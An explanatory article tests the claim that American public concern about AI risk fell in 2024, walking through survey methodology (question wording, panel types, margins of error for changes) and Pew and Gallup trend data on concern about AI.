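# Did public concern about AI risk fall in 2024? What repeated surveys show

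## The claim that the public stopped worrying about AI in 2024

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) means how worrying or harmful people say AI is in surveys. Pew Research Center, Gallup, YouGov and other pollsters track it in the United States, each with its own questions. In 2023, well-known researchers and company heads warned that AI might one day wipe out humanity, and the press covered their warnings widely. In 2024, several commentators wrote that the scare was over. Some meant only that companies and governments had moved on, but others meant that the public had too, which can be checked against polls.

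### The warnings of 2023

The warnings followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center, a non-profit, wanted to make it easier for experts to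 voice such fears and to show how many shared them. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

In *2023*, a review of the year for Techdirt, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a fierce critic of the people behind both documents, traced how the warnings spread. In her account, the turning point was a New York Times columnist's story about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. By June, Time magazine had run a cover with the words "The End of Humanity", and advocates of a halt were soon speaking in the US Senate and the House of Lords. Weiss-Blatt quoted one of their allies, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, as saying that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate". She also pointed out that many who signed the pause letter did not think AI could end humanity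 and were concerned about other risks.

### The verdicts of 2024

In February, *Behind the Curtain* (2024), a column on the American news site Axios, said that most people ignored or dismissed talk of extinction because it seemed too ludicrous to be true. In April the New Straits Times (2024) reported that attention had turned from existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, to the resources that AI development consumes. In May, the week OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the company, Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight*, using a mocking name for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. That same month governments met in Seoul for a smaller sequel to the AI safety summit that Britain had hosted the previous November, and Fast Company Middle East covered the outcome in *The global AI safety movement is already dead*.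 Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of Luminance, speculated in TechInformed that everyone was suffering from "AI fatigue". In October the investor Nathan Benaich (2024) wrote in *State of AI Report 2024* that discussion of existential risk had "cooled off". In December Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2024* that during the year "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down."

Most of this evidence concerned companies, lawmakers and the press. Axios argued that OpenAI had lost its last influential leader who would question its chief executive's push to release products fast, and that every competitor now shared his outlook. Fast Company Middle East pointed to the absence of Canada and the Netherlands from the guest list for the Seoul summit. Semafor repeated this as a sign of "diminishing interest in safety" in a report mainly about new safety commitments by sixteen AI companies. In Techdirt,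 Weiss-Blatt cited second thoughts in Europe about the EU's AI Act, the California governor's veto of the AI safety bill SB-1047, and Donald Trump's choice of officials. Benaich's publication, Air Street Press, wrote that existential risk had taken "a back seat" as companies tried to make money. Its longer article *Vibe shifts* added that frightening predictions about AI-made bioweapons and election misinformation had not come true, and that technology companies were adjusting to the likely return of Trump.

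A few of these pieces do mention the public. Axios wrote in May that predictions of doom looked "increasingly far-fetched" as people got used to how limited and frustrating the AI tools then on sale could be. The hosts of a 2024 podcast episode, *Still waiting for Terminator*, said that "the public at large", along with regulators and the media, was turning to nearer problems such as discrimination, privacy violations and misinformation. That shift would change what people worry about, but total worry could stay the same or even grow.

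The May article in Axios, the pieces in Fast Company Middle East, Techdirt and Air Street Press, and Benaich's published summary of the October report did not cite any opinion polls. The writers may still have noticed a real change. But a governor can veto a bill for reasons unrelated to voters' views, and a short guest list in Seoul is poor evidence of what the American public thinks.

People continued to make the claim after 2024. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5, attributed a new calm among "AI doomers" largely to a belief that the model had disappointed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), "Collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world". Six months later people were talking about it again. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break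 the internet*, reported more than 100 million views for a post in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of catastrophe. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million.

### Concern, salience and attention

Views of a post measure how much attention a subject gets, not how much it frightens people. Suppose a woman in Los Angeles tells a pollster that earthquakes are very dangerous but otherwise never mentions them. Her concern is high, but the salience of earthquakes is low for her. Salience is how readily a subject comes to mind, or how high it ranks among problems, when nobody prompts the person. If the pollster asks her an open question about the biggest problem facing California, she will say rent. Attention is how much news coverage, searching and discussion a subject receives. Attention to earthquakes jumps after a tremor and falls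 again within weeks, while her answer about the danger may not change.

Pollsters usually gauge salience by asking people to name "the most important problem" facing the country in their own words. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed that the answers are hard to interpret because an issue can matter a great deal to someone without being a problem at the moment, as national security can in peacetime. Wlezien therefore multiplied each issue's importance to the person (I) by the degree to which it is currently a problem (P). In this model, the person names the issue with the largest product.

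Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has an importance of 3 and a problem score of 4, for a product of 12, while the cost of living has an importance of 5 and a problem score of 2, for a product of 10. The person names AI. If prices then rise and the problem score for the cost of living goes up to 3, its product becomes 15, and the person names it instead, although the product for AI is still 12. Wlezien found signs of such crowding out in Gallup's records. Between 1945 and 1972, mentions of the economy tended to rise when mentions of foreign affairs fell.

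Political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the site Good Authority, argue that a pandemic or an economic crisis can push immigration out of voters' minds without easing their worry about it. The 2024 presidential election could have had the same effect on AI, so a drop in the share of Americans who named AI unprompted that year would be weak evidence that they had become less afraid of it.

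### What "AI risk" can mean in a poll

The pause letter raised four concerns: that machines could flood the world with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, replace humanity with nonhuman minds, or take control of civilisation from humans. A person can worry about one of these and not the others. In the surveys that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) brings together, the fear of losing work is far more common than the fear of disaster: 53% of respondents in an international survey expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, while 12% of Americans in another survey feared catastrophic outcomes from highly capable AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also describes the public as more worried about concrete matters such as jobs than about the end of humanity.

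A poll on "AI risk" may cover any of several things. Some questions name a particular harm, such as unemployment or misinformation. A net-harm question asks whether AI does more harm than good, so the answer also depends on AI's benefits. A student who starts to find ChatGPT useful may stop answering "more harm" even though her fears haven't changed. YouGov's extinction question asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. YouGov also used the Center for AI Safety's sentence as a poll question, putting it to 1,001 American voters in July 2023 on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That question is about priorities, so a voter who thinks extinction very unlikely can still agree that governments should guard against it.

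*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, asked about specific situations, including a job under threat from AI and AI-generated calls that trick people into giving up personal information. In separate questions, respondents weighed AI's risks against its benefits on a seven-point scale, and then said whether future advances would be good or bad for jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life.

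Specialists' answers also depend on the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts and 24 risks, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Another explanation suggested in the study is that risks outside an expert's field may come to mind for reasons other than their severity.

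### The fatigue hypothesis

The verdicts of 2024 explain, mostly in fragments, why worry should have faded. Together these fragments form the fatigue hypothesis, which is that concern about AI risk fell in 2024 because people tired of the subject or thought that AI progress had slowed. The hypothesis has three linked steps.

1. Attention to AI risk fell.
2. People came to think that AI progress had slowed.
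3. Their concern fell as a result.

Each link should show up in the answers to trend questions, which pollsters repeat word for word to measure change over time.

If attention fell, fewer people in 2024 than in 2023 should say they have heard or read a lot about AI, and fewer should name it unprompted as a problem. There should also be fewer news stories and searches. Steady or rising figures would refute the link only if they measure the right subject, because coverage of AI in general could grow while coverage of extinction shrinks, which is roughly what the New Straits Times and the podcast hosts described.

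The belief that AI progress had slowed is harder to trace. Many people in the business press were disappointed with AI that summer. *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) described the mood in August. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting ‘Trough of Disillusionment’* reported the consultancy Gartner's view that generative AI, which produces text and images, had passed its "Peak of Inflated Expectations". The German broadcaster DW described fears of a collapse when shares in the chipmaker Nvidia dropped in August and September. But Gartner's complaint was that investments had yet to deliver the expected business value, and a share price reflects what investors expect to earn. Neither measures how fast the technology was improving. Benaich, who thought the talk of existential risk had cooled, recorded "significant advances in capabilities" in the same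 report.

The hypothesis requires only that the public thought AI progress had slowed, whether or not it had. If so, repeated survey questions about the speed of AI development, or about when machines will match human abilities, should show answers moving towards "slower" and "later" during 2024. If people expected powerful AI as soon as they had in 2023, or sooner, the hypothesis fails. If no pollster asked, this part of the hypothesis is untested, and a fall in concern would not show that people thought progress had slowed.

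The last link requires concern to have fallen between 2023 and the end of 2024, so steady or rising concern would refute it. The fall should have come after the fall in attention and been steepest among people who think progress has stalled. Concern about extinction, which depends on what future systems can do, should also have fallen more steeply than concern about telephone scams, which 2024 systems can already carry out. A fall that appeared only in questions about net harm would be better explained by people starting to find AI useful.

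People may also get bored with a warning, whatever they think about the pace of research. If attention and concern both fell while expectations of progress held up, this simpler version of the hypothesis could still be right, but Axios' remark about the limits and frustrations of AI tools would be wrong.

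## How to tell whether two surveys show a real change

Suppose that 40% of Americans tell a pollster in 2023 that they are very concerned about AI, and that 36% say so in 2024. These invented figures may mean that some people calmed down. But the pollster may also have reworded the question, reached a different sort of person or asked in an unusual week, and two samples of the same public rarely agree exactly anyway. A reader can test these explanations in order:

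1. Compare the questionnaires. The wording, the answer options and the questions that came just before should be the same.
2. Compare the methods. Both surveys should cover the same population and use the same panel, screening and weighting.
3. Find out when the interviews took place and what was in the news at the time.
4. Calculate whether the difference exceeds sampling error, which is the variation that comes from questioning a sample instead of everyone.
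5. If it does not, work out the largest change that the data still allow.

The arithmetic comes late because it cannot rescue a comparison between two different questions.

### Matching the questions

In May 2023, YouGov found that 35% of British adults were pessimistic about AI's impact and 19% were optimistic. That same month, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked people to score AI's impact on society from 0 to 10, and 41% gave positive scores while 27% gave negative ones. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, reports both results. Comparing the two surveys as if the second had been taken later would suggest a rise in optimism that did not happen.

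Adding a few words to a question can change survey results a lot. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned possible American casualties in the thousands. If people can read a question in two ways, as they can YouGov's extinction question, identical wording doesn't remove the ambiguity, but it at least keeps it the same in each survey.

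Agree-or-disagree questions can also mislead because some people agree with almost any statement. According to Pew Research Center, this is more common among less educated and less informed people, and when an interviewer is present. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* shows that this habit can distort the links between beliefs as well as the number of people who seem to hold them. Someone who agrees with every statement will appear to fear both job losses and extinction, so the two fears will look more closely related than they are. The bias affects trends less, because if both surveys use the same agree-or-disagree question, it inflates both figures by about the same amount and largely disappears when one is subtracted from the other. It does not disappear if the pollster switches between surveys to a choice of two opposing statements,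 which Pew considers the better format.

Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers to later ones. In December 2008, 88% of Americans who had just been asked to rate President George W. Bush said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. If a pollster in 2024 put new questions about deepfakes before an old question about AI in general, the concern figure might rise or fall without anyone having changed their mind. Questions that ask people to name a problem in their own words are especially prone to this effect, because people tend to mention whatever the survey has just brought up.

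The share of people who expect harm from AI can fall because more people are unsure. In the World Risk Poll, an international survey, the share of North Americans who expected AI mostly to harm people in their country fell from 47% in 2019 to 34% in 2021. The share who expected AI mostly to help also fell, from 41% to 33%, while the share who gave neither answer rose from 12% to 33%. As Dreksler and colleagues point out, more people said they had no opinion. Among those who did choose between help and harm, the share choosing harm fell only from about 53% to 51%. These shares can also shift when a pollster starts to show "not sure" on the screen or moves from telephone to web, where people can no longer volunteer an answer that isn't listed. Only 11% of the AI questions in the review's database offered a "don't know" option.

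### Matching the people who answer

Some polls cover all adults and others only voters, like the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll on the Center for AI Safety's sentence, so a difference between the two kinds may not reflect a change over time. Results can also differ because of how pollsters recruit respondents. Pew uses a probability panel, a standing group recruited by random selection, usually by writing to a random sample of home addresses. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, a standing group of volunteers, many of whom signed up for small rewards, and weights their answers to make the sample resemble the population.

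Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three probability-based panels in 2021, each with about 5,000 people. Pew checked the answers on 28 subjects, such as work, health and voting, against official figures. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability-based panels by 2.6. On the subjects that Pew could also check by age, the opt-in samples were off by 11.2 points for adults under 30, which is a reason to distrust dramatic findings about young adults from such samples.

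Random selection does not guarantee accuracy, however. All three of Pew's probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, apparently because people who join such panels are unusually active citizens. The opt-in samples did better on that measure. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that the industry should stop treating random selection as a sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both kinds of survey. There is no official figure for how worried Americans are about AI, so this kind of check can't show which kind of panel measures that worry better.

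A biased panel can still measure a trend accurately if its bias stays the same. Suppose an opt-in panel overstates concern by six points in both 2023 and 2024 and shows a four-point fall between them. That four-point fall is correct, but it would be wrong if the bias had changed between the two surveys.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) shows how that could happen. Mercer, a methodologist at Pew, surveyed 11,114 people from opt-in sources in November 2024. Some were bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 7% answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen questions. Placing an answer first raised the share of people who chose it by seven points on average. Pew Research Center (2019) found smaller order effects in surveys of its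 own probability panel from 2015 to 2018. The average effect was three points when people ticked all the items that applied, and zero when they had to answer each item separately.

Mercer then removed suspicious respondents in three different ways. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were level at 48% each among people who said they had voted. After removing respondents flagged by an automated check, nearly half the sample, Harris led by six points. If a panel company tightened its screening between 2023 and 2024, an AI trend could shift in the same way even if nobody's opinion had changed. For instance, if "very concerned" is the first option on a scale, careless respondents would probably push the concern figure up, and removing them would look like a fall in public concern.

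In Pew's 2021 samples, 8% of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least ten of sixteen questions. The questions were not quite the same as in late 2024, but the problem seems to have been about as bad in both years, which is some reassurance about 2024 itself. Later years may be worse. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of survey methods, described how a fraudster with five AI bots could in theory earn $30,000 a month by filling in opt-in surveys. An opt-in trend that runs to 2026 therefore needs a closer look at its screening than one that stops in 2024.

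Changes in weighting can cause the same problem. After a 2016 study, Pew moved its recruitment from telephone to mail and began to weight its results for volunteering and religion. Such changes are meant to make each survey more accurate, but they can make it harder to compare with older ones.

### Checking the dates

The date that counts is the date of the interviews. Mercer's figures came out in August 2026, but they describe November 2024.

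An opinion survey measures people's views during a particular week or fortnight. Dreksler and colleagues warn that a major event, such as the call to pause AI development, may change people's views straight afterwards. The pause letter and the statement on extinction both appeared in the spring of 2023, so a survey from that June may have been taken when concern was unusually high. If concern was lower in June 2024, it may have returned to its earlier level rather than fallen because the public grew tired of the subject. A comparison that began in 2022, before ChatGPT, might even show a rise. With only two surveys, the starting month can determine whether concern appears to have risen or fallen, so a series that includes at least one survey from before the spring of 2023 is much better evidence.

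### Calculating the margin

The margin of error that pollsters print with a survey applies to a single percentage. A change between two surveys has a larger margin of its own. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula for two independent random samples. If p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the surveys, the standard error of the difference is

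SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Each term under the root is the variance of one survey's figure. The variances add because the two samples are drawn independently. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. If opinion had not changed, about 95 in 100 such pairs of surveys would differ by less than this margin.

For a fall from 40% to 36%, with 1,000 people in each survey, the two terms are 0.00024 and 0.00023. The standard error is 0.0217, or about 2.2 percentage points, and the margin is about 4.3 points. The four-point fall is smaller than the margin, so it could be chance. Franklin gives a nearly identical real example, in which approval of President Bush fell from 36% in January 2007 to 32% in February in two polls of about 1,000 people. That fall was also within the margin for the change, which was 4.15 points.

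Even 4.3 points is too small for most real surveys, because the formula gives every respondent equal weight. Pollsters give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, so the results depend heavily on those people's answers. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance. Langer Research Associates' *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, includes a formula for estimating the part due to weighting: the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights, times the number of respondents. If half of a sample of 1,000 had a weight of 0.3 and the other half a weight of 1.7, the design effect would be about 1.5, and the sample would be only as precise as a simple random sample of about 670 people.

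In the formula, each survey's variance is multiplied by its own design effect, d:

SE = √[ d₁p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + d₂p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With a design effect of 1.5 in both surveys, the margin of error for the change grows from 4.3 points to about 5.2. Each survey would then need about 1,700 people for a fall from 40% to 36% to exceed the margin. According to Langer Research Associates, many published polls leave the design effect out of their margins, so it is worth checking whether a poll includes it.

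In very large samples, by contrast, even a small change can pass the test. With 10,000 people in each survey and the same design effect, the margin is about 1.6 points, so a two-point change would pass. But that change might be too small to matter, or a slight shift in who joins the panel might have caused it. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), Kennedy called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric". It covers only chance differences in who is sampled and leaves out other errors, such as those caused by people not responding.

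Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, suggest a wider measure, the square root of the largest plausible mean square error. Mean square error is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the invented example, the standard error with weighting is about 2.7 points. If the bias could have changed by up to three points between the surveys, the square root of 2.7² + 3² is about 4.0, as large as the fall.

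The formula has a weaker basis for opt-in panels, because their samples aren't random. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) as calling a margin of sampling error for such a sample "misleading". Some pollsters report a credibility interval instead, but AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) cautions that it depends on assumptions that may be difficult to validate. Pollsters who use random samples make assumptions too. AAPOR guidance (2016) notes that users of both kinds of sample generally assume their estimates are roughly unbiased. For a YouGov trend, the formula still gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect. A change well inside the margin tells the reader little, and one just outside it is weak evidence of a real change.

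Chance also makes some differences look like real changes: if opinion has not moved on any of twenty AI questions, a test at the 95% level will still flag about one of them on average. A surprising result deserves more trust once other surveys repeat it. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* also explains that a series of polls moving steadily in one direction can be evidence of a real trend, even if every change from one poll to the next is within the margin of error.

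### What "no significant change" leaves open

A fall of four points with a margin of 5.2 is consistent with both a real fall and no change, so it does not show that concern held steady. The 95% confidence interval, which is the observed change plus or minus the margin, runs from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 1.2.

If the second survey had found 39% instead of 36%, most reports would say that nothing had changed, even though the interval for the change would run from a fall of about six points to a rise of about four. A six-point fall in one year would support the fatigue hypothesis. To claim stability, an analyst should first decide how small a change is too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit is three points either way, two surveys of 1,000 people each are too small to show stability.

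Real changes are even harder to detect in small groups. A simple random sample of 1,067 Americans would include about 160 Hispanic adults. The margin of error for a single percentage among them is about eight points, and the margin for a change between two surveys is larger. A finding that young people or Hispanics "stayed just as worried" therefore usually has an interval wide enough to include a large change.

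### Following the same people

Most polls that track opinion are repeated cross-sections, which ask the same questions of a new sample each time. They can show that concern in the population fell from 40% to 36%, but not who changed their minds. The same drop would appear if 4% of people stopped being concerned and no one else changed, or if 20% stopped being concerned while 16% became concerned.

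In a true panel study, the same people answer the question twice, which makes it possible to tell these cases apart. It is also usually more precise. Suppose 1,000 people answer both times, and 200 of them stop being very concerned while 160 others start. Franklin's formula for the difference between two shares in a single sample gives a margin of 3.7 points before weighting, so the same four-point fall would exceed sampling error. If only 40 people had changed their answers, all towards less concern, the margin would be 1.2 points.

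A panel study could help test the fatigue hypothesis, mainly by showing the order of events: whether the same people who came to think that AI progress had slowed later worried less. But people drop out of panels, and answering questions about AI every few months may lead some of those who stay to read about it. Pew's surveys fall between a panel study and a series of independent samples. They draw on a standing panel, but its membership changes, and Pew usually reports results for the public as a whole. When some of the same people answer both surveys, the formula for independent samples tends to slightly overstate the error in the measured change.

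### The shortage of trend questions

All of this requires repeated questions, and pollsters have repeated few about AI. The database behind the Centre for the Governance of AI's January 2025 review contains about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. More than half of the surveys date from 2022 and 2023. The database records the sampling method for 112 studies. Of these, 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population.

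Dreksler and colleagues found "mixed evidence" on whether people were becoming more positive or more negative about AI. Pew recorded a large rise in concern during 2023, while Monmouth University's American results appeared unchanged since 2015. In one British government survey, views became slightly more positive between 2019 and 2022, while in another they became more pessimistic between 2022 and 2023. The surveys differ in their questions and years, so their results may not contradict each other, but they also can't be combined into one trend.

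The review mainly criticizes the lack of good tracking studies. Germany had a monthly survey of about 1,000 people from 2020 to 2024, but the review identified no long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. This slightly overstates the gap, because the review itself uses a question that YouGov asks Americans twice a year. The share who were fairly or very worried that their own kind of work would be automated in their lifetime rose from 23% in 2021 to 33% in 2024. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) counts this series among the few that allow comparison over time.

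The database stops in 2023, so it cannot show what happened in 2024. Just after 2024, when the public had supposedly lost interest, the review predicted that concern would grow as people heard more about AI and felt its effects on their work.

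## Pew and Gallup: general concern held steady while perceived harm fell

Pew Research Center and Gallup each asked a large American probability panel a general question about AI in both 2023 and 2024, and the results differ. Pew asks whether the spread of AI makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup, in a yearly survey with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. Over the year, the share who were mainly concerned fell by one percentage point in Pew's surveys, while the share who saw more harm than good fell by nine points in Gallup's. Both results can be right, because Gallup's question weighs harm against good, and people may see more good in AI without worrying less about it.

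### Pew's measure of concern

Pew asks people how they feel about the growing role of AI in everyday life. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2025) published the answers from 2021 to August 2024, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* has the series up to June 2026.

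| Interviews | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and warnings about extinction were in the news. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, the share who were mainly concerned rose even among people who had heard a lot about AI, from 31% to 47%. Among those who had heard a little, it rose by 19 points to 58%. The overall share then hardly changed for three years.

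The 2023 and 2024 surveys are easy to compare because the wording in Pew Research Center (2023) is the same as in 2024. In both years, Pew first explained AI in a sentence and asked people how much they had heard about it. Pew also randomized the order of the first two answers, so respondents who carelessly picked whichever came first could not push the total in one direction. Only the 2021 question differed slightly, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

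Pew did change one part of its method in June 2024, when it began to interview a few panel members by telephone. Until then, all of them had answered online. According to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 215 of the 5,410 people in the August 2024 survey answered by telephone. That is about 4% of the sample, so before weighting, their level of concern would have had to be off by 25 points to move the total by one point.

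Pew could have missed a fall of up to about three points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change from 2023 to 2024. The upper end is a rise of about one point. Pew reports a margin of error of 1.6 points for 2024. A simple random sample of 5,410 people would have a margin of 1.3, so the design effect is about 1.4. Assuming the same design effect for the 11,201 people who answered in 2023, that year's margin is about 1.1 points. The margin for the change is the square root of 1.6² + 1.1², or about 1.9 points.

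Pew publishes whole percentages, so 52% and 51% could stand for 52.4% and 50.6%. This rounding widens the range a little, making the largest fall consistent with the data nearly four points. Someone who considers a change of less than three points too small to matter could almost call this stability. The data rule out a nine-point fall like Gallup's. Even a four-point fall would have undone less than a third of the rise since 2022.

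Concern may still have declined slowly as people tired of the subject. It slipped again in June 2025, to 50% of 5,023 people surveyed, but the two-point fall since 2023 is about as large as its margin of error. By June 2026 the figure was back at 52%.

### Age and party beneath Pew's total

A total can stay steady while groups within it move sharply in opposite directions. Pew Research Center reported the following shares of each age group as more concerned than excited.

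| Year | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2024 concern fell by one to three points in all four groups, but none of these falls is larger than its margin of error. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of 4.2 points for adults under 30 in the 2025 survey, which was about as large as the 2024 one. The margin for the change between 2023 and 2024 in that age group would be about five points, so their concern could have fallen by as much as eight points or risen by as much as two.

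The falls in the four age groups, weighted by each group's approximate size, average about two points. This suggests that the unrounded fall in the total was closer to two points than to one, which would put it at the edge of sampling error. A small real decline in 2024 is therefore quite likely, though it would have left concern far above its 2022 level.

The big changes came later, between 2024 and 2026, when concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by nine among those aged 50 to 64, while the total moved by one. The 50-to-64 group is the best evidence in Pew's data of people becoming less worried. Its figure dropped by 12 points between 2023 and 2026, but only three of those points came in 2024.

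Supporters of the two main parties also moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) counts independents with the party they lean towards. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but the share who were mainly concerned fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Among Democrats it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. A typical Pew sample of 5,000 includes about 2,300 Republicans and 2,600 Democrats, so both changes since 2023 are too large to be chance.

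The fatigue hypothesis fits the Republican figures but not the Democratic ones, though boredom with warnings about AI should have affected both parties. A change of government is a more natural explanation for a partisan split, and another of Pew's trend questions supports it. In August 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Answers to questions about AI may partly reflect people's opinion of whoever is in charge of it.

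### Pew's other questions in August 2024

Pew asked many other questions about AI in August 2024. Most were new, so they can't show whether concern had fallen since 2023, but they do show that it was widespread when it had supposedly eased. Pew asked about seven possible problems, and a majority of Americans were extremely or very concerned about each. The share was 78% for people using AI to impersonate others, 70% for AI misusing personal information, 66% for inaccurate information from AI, 56% for job losses, and 55% for bias in AI's decisions, the lowest of the seven.

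Some 43% of respondents thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them personally, 24% thought the opposite, and the rest were unsure. A majority (58%) worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

The question closest to the warnings of 2023 was about the chance that AI would "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years. Some 35% of Americans considered this extremely or very likely, another 32% somewhat likely, and only 18% unlikely. Major harm can mean much less than extinction, so the 35% may include people who didn't expect a catastrophe.

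Between August and October 2024, Pew asked the same question about concern and excitement of 1,013 people in the United States who had presented or published work at AI conferences. Of these experts, 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned. They were not a random sample of everyone in the field, but a commentator who mainly talked to people like them could easily have concluded that worry about AI was over.

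In August 2024, Pew repeated a set of questions from November 2021 about how well the people who design AI take different groups into account. The share of Americans who thought designers took women into account very or somewhat well fell from 36% to 27%, and the share who thought so about men fell from 51% to 42%. The shares also fell for all four racial and ethnic groups the survey asked about. Nobody asked these questions in 2023, so the shares could have fallen steadily, or dipped and then partly recovered.

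The later surveys repeated several of the 2024 questions, and none of the answers became more favourable:

- The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71% by June 2026.
- The share who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% to 61% by June 2025.
- The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% by February 2026. The equivalent figure for companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%.

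In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also found that 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over 20 years. The figure for a similar question in August 2024 was 34%, but that question was about the impact on "the U.S.", so the two are not strictly comparable. These increases could mean that concern recovered from a low point in 2024 or, equally, that it had been growing all along. There are no 2023 readings for these questions to settle which is right.

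Pew's data also help show whether people had stopped hearing about AI. The share who had heard or read a lot about it rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in August 2024 and 47% in 2025. The 2024 rise is well outside the margin of error and is the opposite of what the fatigue hypothesis predicts. But this is a weak test because the question covers everything a person has ever heard, so someone who read a great deal about AI in 2023 and nothing in 2024 could still truthfully answer "a lot". The figure was 48% in February 2026, but by then Pew had dropped the sentence explaining what AI is.

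The rise in reported AI use is harder to dismiss. In February 2024, 22% of Americans said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, and 27% said so in August. The share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025.

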